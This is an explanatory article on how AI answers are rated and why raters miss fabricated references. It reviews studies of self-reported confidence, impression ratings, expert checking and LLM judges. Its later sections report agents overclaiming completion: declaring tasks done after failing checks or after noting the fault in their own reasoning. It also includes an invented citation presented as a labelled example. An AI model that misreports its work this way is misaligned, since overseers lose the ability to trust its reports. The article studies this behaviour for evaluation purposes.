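# Quality ratings and expert checking of AI answers: why a reviewer who calls an answer reliable may miss fabricated content

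## What does a score for an AI answer measure?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers a question by generating text that fits it. Some of that text may be made up, such as a court case or study that never existed. Developers, researchers and the organisations that buy these systems score the answers to judge them. The model itself, a person who reads the answer, or a specialist who checks it against the literature may give the score, and their scores for the same answer can be very different.

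Take an invented example. A hospital pharmacist asks a chatbot whether a patient on lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, can take ibuprofen. The chatbot replies:

> Ibuprofen can raise blood lithium levels by reducing how much lithium the kidneys clear. In a study of 212 outpatients, Halvorsen and Pritchard (*Journal of Clinical Psychopharmacology*, 2014) found an average rise of 34% within one week. The patient's lithium level should be checked five days after the first dose of ibuprofen.

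The pharmacology is sound and the journal exists. The study does not, and neither do its 212 outpatients or its 34%.

The model gives its confidence as 95% when asked. A colleague of the pharmacist rates the answer 5 out of 5 for reliability because the mechanism matches what she learned and the answer names a source. A clinical pharmacologist then checks each claim. She confirms the rise in lithium level, the kidney mechanism and the monitoring advice in a reference work on drug interactions. She searches the journal's 2014 issues and a medical database for the two authors and finds nothing. Three of the four claims are correct, but the fourth is false, and it contains the answer's only figure for how much the level rises, which someone might copy into a hospital protocol.

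### Three kinds of score

The 95% is a self-reported score: a rating, confidence figure or claim of completion that a model gives for its own output. A closing line such as "I have checked all references" is another example. The score is based on whatever the model had when it wrote the answer, meaning the question, the patterns left by its training, and any pages it retrieved. It adds only a few words to the output. Its weakness is that it has the same origin as the answer, so whatever in the model produced Halvorsen and Pritchard can also produce confidence in them. The figure alone also doesn't show whether the model looked anything up.

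The colleague's 5 is an impression rating, a score that a person gives after reading an answer without checking its claims against sources. She spends a minute or two on the rating and relies only on the text and her own memory. She can catch a contradiction, a gap, or a claim she knows to be false, but she will miss a false claim that agrees with everything she knows. The term describes what the scorer did, so it also applies to a 5 from a professor of pharmacology who only reads the answer.

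The pharmacologist did expert verification, in which someone competent in the field checks the answer claim by claim against sources or a known truth. Anyone can search for a title, but judging whether a paper's result supports the sentence that cites it takes knowledge of the field. Checking three sentences might take half an hour. RAND, a US research organisation, names the high cost and slow speed of expert grading as the main constraint on evaluating language models at scale.

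Verification can also miss problems. A reviewer who starts from the claims in an answer can overlook what it left out, such as a warning for patients with kidney disease. A search can also fail to find a source that exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that academic indexes do not cover US case law, so a court case missing from them may be real. Naboulsi therefore looks up legal citations in CourtListener, a database of court opinions, and records unmatched ones as unverifiable instead of fabricated. Experts checking an answer sometimes have to mark a citation as unverifiable too.

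### Kinds of error

Fabricated content is a fact, event, quotation or reference that the model invented. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for citations in Chinese legal research reports, describes an AI-written report that relied on a "Public Data Management Regulation". The title sounds official, but the benchmark's checking procedure could not match it to any statute, judicial interpretation or regulation. Made-up academic references tend to have real parts. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field recombined into new author lists, and titles that nearly paraphrase those of existing papers. Each part looks correct by itself, and the lithium reference is built the same way.

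Other errors can appear in the same place in an answer and look much the same to a reader, but they differ in what it takes to find them.

| Error | How it might look in the lithium answer | Visible in the text alone? | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Halvorsen and Pritchard (2014) | No | A search of the journal and of indexes that cover the field |
| Wrong details for a real source | A real paper with the wrong year | No | The paper's index entry |
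| Real source that does not support the claim | A paper on healthy young volunteers, cited for elderly patients | Rarely | Reading the paper |
| Outdated fact | A target blood level that a later guideline lowered | Only if the reader knows the new guideline | The current guideline |
| Wrong inference | "Ibuprofen raises lithium levels, so every painkiller does" | Often | The reasoning itself |

An outdated fact was once true, and a source for it exists. A wrong inference can start from correct premises, which is why *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists inferential errors separately from factual and referential ones. Careful readers have the best chance of catching inferential errors, but only when the answer states every premise. "Ibuprofen reduces clearance, so halve the lithium dose" reads smoothly, but a reader needs to know pharmacology to tell whether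 the dose follows.

Human scholars have long cited real sources for claims those sources do not support. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding before verifying*, give the example of a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which later authors widely cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. He and colleagues grade such citations by how far the source departs from the claim. A citation is a major error if the source is unrelated to the topic, covers the topic but never discusses the claim, discusses the claim but has its values or interpretation misreported, or states the opposite. It is a minor error if the claim has some basis in the source but overreaches it, for instance by generalising too far. An expert who only confirms that a reference appears in a database has not checked for any of these errors.

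Reviewers can catch some of these errors from memory, but memory helps very little with a fabricated reference. A pharmacist may well recall that a guideline changed. But no one has read every paper in a field, so failing to recognise Halvorsen and Pritchard is weak evidence that the reference is made up, and a sensible reader will assume she just hasn't come across it.

Many writers call all of this "hallucination", but the term covers errors that differ in ways that matter for counting. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality errors, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the prompt or from material the user supplied. A reader may already have the document that reveals a faithfulness error. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping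 schemes of this kind in use and concludes that researchers have not agreed on the categories.

The disagreement affects how reference errors are counted. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) separates references with wrong details that still lead to a real publication, references that lead to none, and real studies credited with content they do not contain. Naboulsi counts a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title paired with author names from a different real work as fabricated, since no such work exists. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, includes shifted years and mismatched venues among its *hallucinated* citations. A reference with a wrong year therefore adds to the error count under *CiteAudit*'s definition but not under Naboulsi's. Two fabrication rates are comparable only if both treat such references the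 same way.

### What "reliable" can mean on a five-point scale

Suppose the colleague's form had one question, "How reliable is this answer?", with points from 1 to 5. Her 5 might mean that the answer was clear, that it covered what the pharmacist needed, that it sounded plausible to someone with her training, or that she had checked it. Someone who saw only the score couldn't tell which she meant. The 5 would be evidence about Halvorsen and Pritchard only if she had checked the answer, and if she had, she would almost certainly have given it a lower score.

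Each point on the scale also needs a meaning. An answer with three true claims and one invented study could get a 4 if the scale measures how much of the answer is right, or a 1 if a single invention is enough to fail the whole answer. Oliveira and colleagues labelled their five points from "Never" to "Always", which suits a question about how often something happens but rather poorly suits one about how bad it is.

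Researchers who collect ratings of machine-written text have often not defined what the ratings measure. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice from before ChatGPT, cites an analysis of 478 questions about text quality in published work. In 279 of them the researchers had not defined the quality they wanted rated, and in 98 they had not even named it. They used "fluency" for 15 different criteria, and "reliable" is at least as open to interpretation.

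Testing specialists also use "reliability" to describe the scores rather than the answer. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from a large US testing organisation, defines reliability as the extent to which scores stay consistent across versions of a test, occasions and raters. It defines validity as the extent to which evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from the scores. If ten pharmacists all give the lithium answer a 5, their ratings agree perfectly. The ratings may also be a valid measure of how clearly the answer reads, but they don't support the conclusion that the study exists.

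### Rubrics, ground truth and LLM judges

The usual remedy for a vague scale is a rubric, a written set of criteria for what a grader should look at and what each score requires. A rubric can produce one holistic score for the whole answer or separate analytic scores, such as one for clarity and one for sources. With analytic scores, the colleague could at least give clarity a 5 and leave sources blank.

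Small changes in a rubric's wording can change which answer a grader chooses. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses three rubrics for choosing between two answers. The standard rubric tells the grader to pick the better or correct answer. The strict one makes any material factual error a ground for rejection. The evidence-first one tells the grader to check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing. If the lithium answer were compared with a plainer one that had no reference, the standard rubric might favour it, while the strict rubric should lead the grader to reject it, provided the grader knows that the study is invented. The evidence-first rubric comes closest to verification, but the graders are language models told to check internally and reply with a single letter, so they can check the answers only against their own memory.

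A language model that scores answers is called an LLM judge, or autograder. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) defines it as a model, a rubric, and a parser. The model receives the rubric and the answer in one prompt and writes a reply, and the parser, a small program, extracts the score from that reply. All three parts affect the score. *PReMISE* (2026) stresses that a new rubric changes what the same judge measures. If the judge refuses or garbles its reply, the parser often records a fixed value such as zero, so a zero may mean either a terrible answer or a reply with no readable score.

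An LLM judge can take the place of any of the three scorers. A model that grades its own answer gives a self-reported score. A different model that only reads the answer does roughly what the colleague did, but with a larger memory. A model that searches databases and opens the cited papers attempts what the pharmacologist did. The term "LLM judge" covers all three, so a reader of an evaluation needs to know what the judge had access to.

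To know whether a grader is right, evaluators need a ground truth, the set of labels they treat as correct. They can search the published literature to check whether a paper exists, but they have no comparable record of the quality of a legal argument or a treatment plan. Acharya and colleagues formally define a true score *y\** for each answer, which nobody can observe, so evaluators instead use reference labels from experts, from several people's pooled judgements, or from another model. In *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal practice, the ground truth is the grades of three human legal experts. Those grades are a respectable standard, but they are still opinions, and how much we can learn from them about invented references depends on whether the experts looked the references up.

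The same question applies to advice to test LLM judges against people. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If those judgements are impression ratings, an LLM judge that matches them perfectly will also pass Halvorsen and Pritchard.

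### Two senses of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two meanings in this field. A calibrated score is a confidence figure that matches how often the output is right. In symbols, for every confidence level *p*,

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

When a calibrated model gives answers a confidence of 95%, 95 in 100 of them are correct. This holds across a large set of answers, so the lithium answer could be one of the five that are wrong. Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. The lithium answer is wrong if every claim must be true, but three-quarters right if each claim is scored separately. Calibration alone does not make a confidence figure useful. If three-quarters of a model's claims are true and it gives each one 75%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist still can't tell which claim to look up.

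Grader calibration means training and testing the people or models that score answers, so that they apply the same standard and their error rates are known. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) describes it as quality control for the essays in a US graduate admissions test. It guards against rater drift, a change over time in how graders interpret and use the scoring criteria. ETS also uses "calibration test" to mean the qualifying test that checks graders' accuracy before live scoring begins. It later monitors graders by comparing their scores with a consensus score agreed by a group of experts. With LLM judges, calibration can also mean a statistical correction in which evaluators compare the judge's scores with labelled examples, estimate its bias and remove it.

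Either kind of calibration can succeed without the other. A model's confidence figures may be well calibrated even when the five people grading its answers each apply a different standard. Graders who have trained until they agree on nearly everything can still all give the lithium answer a 5 if their rubric doesn't include looking up references.

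## Do answers that reviewers rate highly also pass a factual check?

Highly rated answers do not reliably pass a factual check. In two medical studies from 2026, specialists rated chatbots' answers about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but a separate check found that some of the chatbots' references did not exist. It is harder to say whether the specialists overlooked those references, because most researchers in this area report one average for the ratings and another for the reference check, so readers can't compare the two for each answer.

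### One impression in place of sixteen criteria

Oliveira and colleagues looked most closely at how raters arrive at a score. One of the team's six communication researchers put questions to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's LeChat, and removed the chatbots' names from the answers. Three evaluators rated the answers without seeing one another's scores. Two analysts also rated them before reading what the evaluators had written, because people who already know about an error tend to think it was easy to spot. The analysts then compared the evaluators' scores and comments with the answers.

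The team worked through 23 questions in three rounds and changed the evaluation form each time. In the first round, evaluators scored answers about public events, such as the 2024 Olympics, from 1 to 5 on sixteen criteria. The second round covered everyday problems, such as a delayed bus, and its form used plain questions instead of the names of criteria. For the third round, the researchers wrote questions designed to mislead, and the evaluators only had to say whether they had noticed any incorrect content, flaws or gaps, and describe them.

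The evaluators confused the criteria with one another. When they scored correctness, they often commented on depth, bias or consistency. When they scored depth, they commented on correctness or how natural the text sounded. When they scored groundedness, which meant whether the answer rested on true facts, they judged how complete the answer was. One evaluator complained that "the data is not fully justified as the response is too brief", although the analysts considered that answer clear and complete. Even with a new form in the second round, evaluators still confused correctness with how recent the information was. Someone who saw only the scores would have taken them for up to sixteen separate measurements per answer, but the evaluators had formed only a few general opinions about completeness, clarity and style.

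Long answers with many references tended to get higher ratings. The second form asked whether the references were real, yet DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal averaged close to 5 with 48 of its sources missing. One evaluator remarked that the two available references were credible. LeChat's answer to the same question had only a few references, and the evaluators trusted it less. The evaluators also missed errors unrelated to references. When LeChat explained how to get a refund for a delayed bus, it relied on rules for air travel and gave the wrong telephone number for the bus company, and no evaluator reported either error.

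### The charter that does not exist

One question in the third round was about changes in the "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", which does not exist. LeChat stated that UNESCO had adopted it in May 2025 and described the changes, and all three evaluators flagged the answer. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist but still listed changes, based on other UNESCO documents, and no evaluator reported a problem with that.

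The evaluators missed this even though the form asked them to look for errors, but whether it was an error is debatable. The analysts reasoned that a charter that does not exist cannot have changed, so everything after Gemini's first statement was speculation. A more generous reader might take the list as a useful account of what UNESCO has done on AI in education and find nothing to report. Nobody outside the team judged which reading was right.

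A clearer case is a question about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Gemini described the event and its outcomes and cited credible sources, but these covered only topics that such a summit might have discussed. Only some of the three evaluators noticed that the summit was fictitious, though all three realised it when they read ChatGPT's answer to the same question. The evaluators were not especially gullible, since they reported some fault in more than 55% of the third round's answers.

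The study is better evidence of how ratings go wrong than of how often they do. Its three evaluators were all members of the research team and knew the study's purpose, and the findings rest on the analysts' reading of their comments. The questions and the form changed together from round to round, so nobody can tell which change affected the evaluators' behaviour. The evaluators and the analysts reported an overwhelming workload. The paper is also inconsistent about which AI systems it tested, since one table lists Claude and Copilot where the text and detailed results list DeepSeek and LeChat.

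### Quality scales beside reference checks

Medical researchers have rated far more answers, usually with scales made for patient leaflets and health websites. DISCERN is a questionnaire about written information on treatment choices, with items on balance, relevance and sources. The Global Quality Scale is a single score from 1 to 5 for quality, flow and usefulness. A rater can complete either without looking anything up. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, a study of answers about knee pain, states that DISCERN does not establish whether individual statements are accurate.

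Reviewers can be generous even when scoring how well an answer identifies its sources. In *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, which covers fasting with kidney disease, ChatGPT-5 scored 3.8 out of 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.9 for making clear what sources they had used, although their answers lacked explicit citations of the literature. Whether an answer is rated highly can also depend on which scale reviewers use. In *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions*, ChatGPT's answers about a hormone disorder had a median score of 4 out of 5 on the Global Quality Scale, but the same answers fell in the "poor" band on DISCERN and scored 0 on a set of criteria for stating authorship, sources, disclosures and date.

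Two groups of researchers added a manual check of references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) asked the three chatbots 20 questions from Quora about rosacea, a chronic inflammation of the facial skin. They ran the test in December 2025 with web search off. A dermatologist scored all 60 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. A nursing specialist searched PubMed and Google Scholar for the 298 references the chatbots supplied. A reference counted as invented if the search found no matching publication, and as inaccurate if the publication existed but a detail such as the year was wrong.

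| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ChatGPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reliability (modified DISCERN, 8 to 40) | 25.60 | 31.45 | 31.95 |
| Mean overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.55 |
| Mean accuracy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.35 | 4.40 |
| Questions for which it gave references | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| References checked | 43 | 152 | 103 |
| Share of invented references per question | 12.5% for one question, none for five | 18.2% to 50.0% | 10.0% to 58.3% |

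The paper does not show which scores went with which references, but for two of the chatbots the mean and standard deviation are enough to work out the accuracy scores. ChatGPT's 20 scores had a mean of 4.35 and a standard deviation of 0.49. With whole-number scores, that is possible only if 13 answers got a 4 and seven got a 5. By the same reasoning, DeepSeek got twelve 4s and eight 5s. Every invented reference from these two chatbots was therefore in an answer that the dermatologist had given at least a 4 for accuracy.

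The dermatologist never saw those references, because the researchers asked for them in a follow-up message and left the replies out of the rating. The result still shows that a specialist's good opinion of an answer is a poor guide to whether the references the same chatbot then supplies are real. Claude invented the fewest references and received the lowest scores, possibly because its answers were less complete. The dermatologist can't have marked it down for declining to cite, since the rated text didn't show which chatbots had cited anything. Because only one dermatologist rated the answers, we also can't know whether a colleague would have ranked the three chatbots in the same order.

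Rao, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education*, come closer to a direct test by checking references that GPT-4 gave in its answers. They collected 354 questions from Reddit about scars and keloids (raised scars that outgrow the original wound). Three plastic surgeons gave the answers average scores of 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy, 4.3 for safety and 4.4 for clinical appropriateness. Of 3,250 references, 383 (11.8%) were invented and another 121 were real but did not properly support the answer, so 15.5% were faulty in total.

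The average scores are consistent with the surgeons giving high scores to many of the answers with invented references, or to none of them. GPT-4 gave about nine references per answer. If each had the same 11.8% chance of being invented, roughly two-thirds of the answers would contain at least one invented reference, and the surgeons must have given many of those answers high scores. But GPT-4 may have invented references in clusters. In the extreme case, all 383 invented references would fit into about 42 answers, and the surgeons could have given all of those low scores without pulling the average far below 4. The researchers have the data to settle the question by tabulating accuracy scores against the number of invented references per answer.

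A surgeon who gave a 4 to an answer with an invented reference may also have judged only the medical advice, and judged it correctly. People do react to visible faults in references. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges chose answers less often when the in-text citations did not match the reference list. An invented paper with a plausible title has no visible fault of this kind.

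### Earlier checks of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

An older study of GPT-4 allows a firmer conclusion about single answers. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 216 clinical questions that medical librarians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had already answered from the literature. The librarians picked out the key points of each earlier answer. Two of them graded GPT-4's answer, generated in spring 2024, by whether it contained those points, and a third person settled disagreements. They graded 180 answers (83%) as correct, 35 as partially correct and one as incorrect.

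GPT-4 often added references without being asked. The librarians searched for all 162 references in a random sample of 66 answers that had them, and found 60. In a typical sample of that size, about 11 answers would be graded below "correct", the top grade. No answer had more than four references, so those 11 could contain at most 44 of the 102 references that the librarians could not find. More than half of the missing references were therefore very probably in answers graded "correct".

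Librarians graded each answer by comparing it with a known good one, which is a form of expert verification, but they verified only the key points. They did not check any other facts that GPT-4 had added, or whether the 60 real references supported the text. An answer could contain every key point along with a false statement and still count as correct. The figure of 102 may overstate how much GPT-4 invented, because many of the references gave only some combination of author, journal and year, which makes a real paper hard to find.

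None of these medical studies reported asking the raters to look up the references. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) let their raters check the answers. They collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help one another. They compared these with the forum's accepted answers and with documentation, and found errors in 52%. They then gave 12 programmers, most of them students, a set of eight questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from the forum. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong. The participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

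The 12 participants failed to recognise that a ChatGPT answer was wrong 39% of the time. Seven of them attributed this to ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between a participant's familiarity with a topic and the errors they overlooked. With so few participants, only a very strong link would have been detectable.

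The participants preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, and in 77% of those cases it was wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so choosing among them at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time, and the 77% partly reflects this. The ratings did distinguish between the two sources. On a five-point scale for correctness, participants gave the human answers an average of 4.41 and ChatGPT's 3.21. Participants therefore favoured the more accurate source overall but still misjudged a large share of the individual wrong answers, which matters because someone about to paste code into a program is relying on an individual answer.

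### Errors in what people write

Text written by people also contains errors for reviewers to catch. For *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), seven general practice doctors wrote 70 simulated patient records. GPT-4 and one of the doctors each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors rated both summaries without knowing who had written which, and had the full record to check against. They noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'.

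They called only one of these a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor raised the dose because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that would have shown any worsening had not yet been done. The invented reason is what a doctor would expect to read, and the rater caught it by checking the record.

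The two counts include only the errors that the raters found. Nobody knows how many they missed in either kind of summary, so the study can't show that reviewers overlook human errors as often as AI errors. It does show that doctors' summaries also need checking. The comparison has other weaknesses too. The raters correctly guessed whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a summary about 90% of the time, and if they looked harder for mistakes in the summaries they took to be GPT-4's, the count for the doctors is too low. They also co-wrote the study. GPT-4 was given the whole record, which made its task easier than answering a medical question from memory and citing papers for it.

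The doctors' summaries got a slightly higher overall rating than GPT-4's, 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00. Accuracy can hardly explain the difference, but superfluous detail might. Raters agreed that a summary had no superfluous information in 92% of ratings for the doctors' summaries, but in only about 40% for GPT-4's. Extra text lowered scores here, while Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators tended to reward it. A doctor with ten minutes for a patient wants a short summary, while someone with an open question may want all the available detail. In both studies, the overall score depended heavily on something other than accuracy.

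### Would more time have helped?

None of these researchers had the same person rate an answer after a quick read and again after time to look things up, so it is unclear whether raters who missed an error would have been able to find it with that time.

Limited time might explain some of the errors that participants missed in Kabir and colleagues' study. Participants had 20 minutes and completed about five questions with two answers each, or about two minutes per answer, including the rating form. The researchers spent about 216 hours labelling the 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer. They were also recording other faults, such as repetition, but they still had far longer to find an error. With 25 minutes per answer, the participants might have missed much less than 39%, or they might have run the code, seen it work on a simple case and passed the answer anyway.

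Extra time probably helps more with some errors than with others. A rater can often check whether a cited paper exists in a few minutes, so the main obstacle to catching an invented one is that nothing in the text prompts the search. Many of ChatGPT's wrong programming answers were wrong because it had misinterpreted the question, and a programmer who had misinterpreted it in the same way could study the answer for hours and still miss the error. A longer session might even have made things worse for Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators, who were already overwhelmed.

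A fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish between these explanations. One group of raters would score a set of answers after reading them, then score them again with a search engine and half an hour per answer. A second group would do the same without the search engine. If scores for the faulty answers fell only in the group that could search, the raters had lacked access to sources. If they fell in both groups, the raters had mainly been in a hurry.

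## How well do models rate their own work?

Models usually rate their own work too highly. Agents (models that carry out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line) tend to report success even when they have failed. The chance of success they predict is often more than double the share of tasks they solve. The scores are still somewhat informative, mainly about which tasks are harder.

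### Obtaining a score and testing it

The simplest way to get a self-reported score is to ask the model for one. A prompt can tell the model to follow its answer with either the probability that it is correct or a grade from 1 to 10. With an agent, evaluators often just read its last message, which usually states whether the task is done.

To test a model's rating of its own work, researchers need to know whether the work was right. Most of the researchers below chose tasks where a program can check this, for example by running tests on code or measuring a designed part. This avoids relying on expert opinion, but nobody can run such a test on a prose answer like the one about lithium, so the error rates may not apply to it.

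Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Evaluators sort answers into bands by stated confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and find the gap in each band between the mean confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |mean confidence − share correct|

The sum runs over the bands, *n* is the number of answers in a band, and *N* is the total.

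The Brier score is calculated for each answer separately and then averaged. Each answer scores (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If we count the lithium answer as wrong, the chatbot's 95% scores 0.95², or about 0.90, and a more cautious 60% would have scored 0.36. A model that always gives 50% scores 0.25, however many of its answers are correct.

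*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that an expected calibration error of zero doesn't show that a model's confidence scores distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

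For agents that simply announce they are done, the matching measure is claim precision, the share of "done" claims that are true.

A more accurate model is not necessarily a better judge of its own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one did not have the best Brier score. Several models scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing.

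### A forecast of 77% and a success rate of 22%

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of overconfidence. Three models each tried 100 randomly chosen programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then read the task and the proposed code change and estimated the probability that the change was correct. It could explore the code but not run the tests. In another version, the reviewing copy had instructions to look for bugs before estimating this probability.

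| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast, bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug hunt | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Brier score, ordinary review | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, bug hunt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score for always forecasting the model's success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

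Gemini had the widest gap after an ordinary review, forecasting 77% success when only 22% of patches succeeded. If it had forecast exactly 77% for every patch, its squared error would have been 0.23², or about 0.05, for each success and 0.77², or about 0.59, for each failure. With 22 successes and 78 failures per 100 patches, the average would be 0.47. Always forecasting 22% would have lowered it to 0.17.

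Gemini's actual score was 0.65, worse than either. Its forecasts must have varied, with little relation to the quality of the patches. A reviewer that gave 100% to 77 patches chosen at random and 0% to the other 23 would also average 77%. Its Brier score and ECE would both be 0.65, almost exactly what Gemini got. Gemini's AUROC of 0.51 is also consistent with forecasts that had little relation to quality.

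The models were also overconfident before they started work. Given only the task description and existing code, Gemini forecast a 99% chance of success on average, GPT 70% and Claude 64%. For all three models, these early forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better than the later reviews did, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In a task about a browser's dark mode, the early forecast was 45% because the model might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewing copy raised the forecast to 82% after reading the patch, but the patch failed.

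Forecasts made during the work were no better. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell by similar amounts on tasks Claude solved and tasks it failed, so a supervisor who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

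The reviewer was a fresh copy of the model that wrote the patch, so these are not quite self-assessments. GPT and Gemini were also overconfident about each other's patches, so a preference for their own output does not explain the result.

### Why looking for bugs helped

The bug hunt lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for all three models. It also cut the share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success from 72% to 45%. One of the failed patches, for a library website, added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after following the code further and finding that a later function would drop the field before anyone saw it.

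That example suggests a more thorough check, but an instruction to find faults could also simply lower a model's confidence in every patch. When most patches fail, lower forecasts of success are more accurate even if the review revealed nothing about any particular patch. Kaddour and colleagues separated these effects by comparing how far confidence fell on good and bad patches.

The bug hunt lowered GPT's forecasts by about the same amount whether patches worked or failed, 11 percentage points and 12 respectively. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models may have found real faults, but with 100 tasks per model neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT, the researchers got a much lower ECE, 0.01, by rescaling its ordinary forecasts with a formula fitted to the outcomes.

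The instruction also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. Even with the instruction, as the table shows, each model would have had a better Brier score if it had ignored the patches and always forecast its own success rate. But it would have needed to know that rate, and a constant forecast doesn't help anyone choose which patch to inspect.

### What "done" is worth

When a model says it has finished a task, it gives no confidence percentage to adjust, so the reader either believes the claim or checks the work. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, studied these claims in computer-aided design. Four models wrote code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from written specifications. A program measured each part and compared it with the requirements. The researchers counted a silent failure when the code produced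 a valid solid, the model claimed to be done, and the part failed at least one check.

With a single attempt and no feedback, the agents claimed success on 153 of 156 parts, and 98 of those claims were true. In 33 of the 55 false claims, the code produced no valid solid, which an engineer would notice immediately. The other 22, or 14.1% of all attempts, were silent failures. In one, the holes in an 8 mm plate were only 5 mm deep.

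The researchers then gave the agents measurements of each part and refused to accept a claim of success until the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. The measurements did not include the target values or a verdict, so the agent still had to compare them with the specification. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%), claim precision rose from 64% to 96%, and ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.09. Agents given the same measurements without this rule had 14 silent failures and a claim precision of 68%. Most of the benefit seems to come from making the agent see the final measurements before it claims success, although the researchers ran half of this comparison three months after the other half.

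The benchmark has only 13 tasks, and the specification for one of them, an L-shaped bracket, can reasonably be read in two ways. Without that task, the rates of silent failure fall to 11.1% and 1.4%, but the contrast remains. The rule also doesn't ensure that an agent acts on what it sees. One agent noted that a hole was half the required length and still reported the part as done, with 60% confidence.

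*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse, keyboard and code. An agent built on the model Qwen3.7-plus fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. It claimed completion 331 times, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were true. It never used its command for declaring failure. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, solved 113 of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its completion claims were true, but it declared failure 142 times.

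Kumar and colleagues compared only two agents, too few to support their conclusion that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble, since the agents also differ in developer, training and surrounding software. The stronger system could decline tasks, and its preliminary stage correctly refused 20 of the 27 impossible ones before any work started. But once the main agent was under way, its report left out signs of trouble that appeared in its reasoning. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later declared the task done. Claims were less reliable in longer runs, with 88% correct when made within ten steps and 41% when made after more than fifty.

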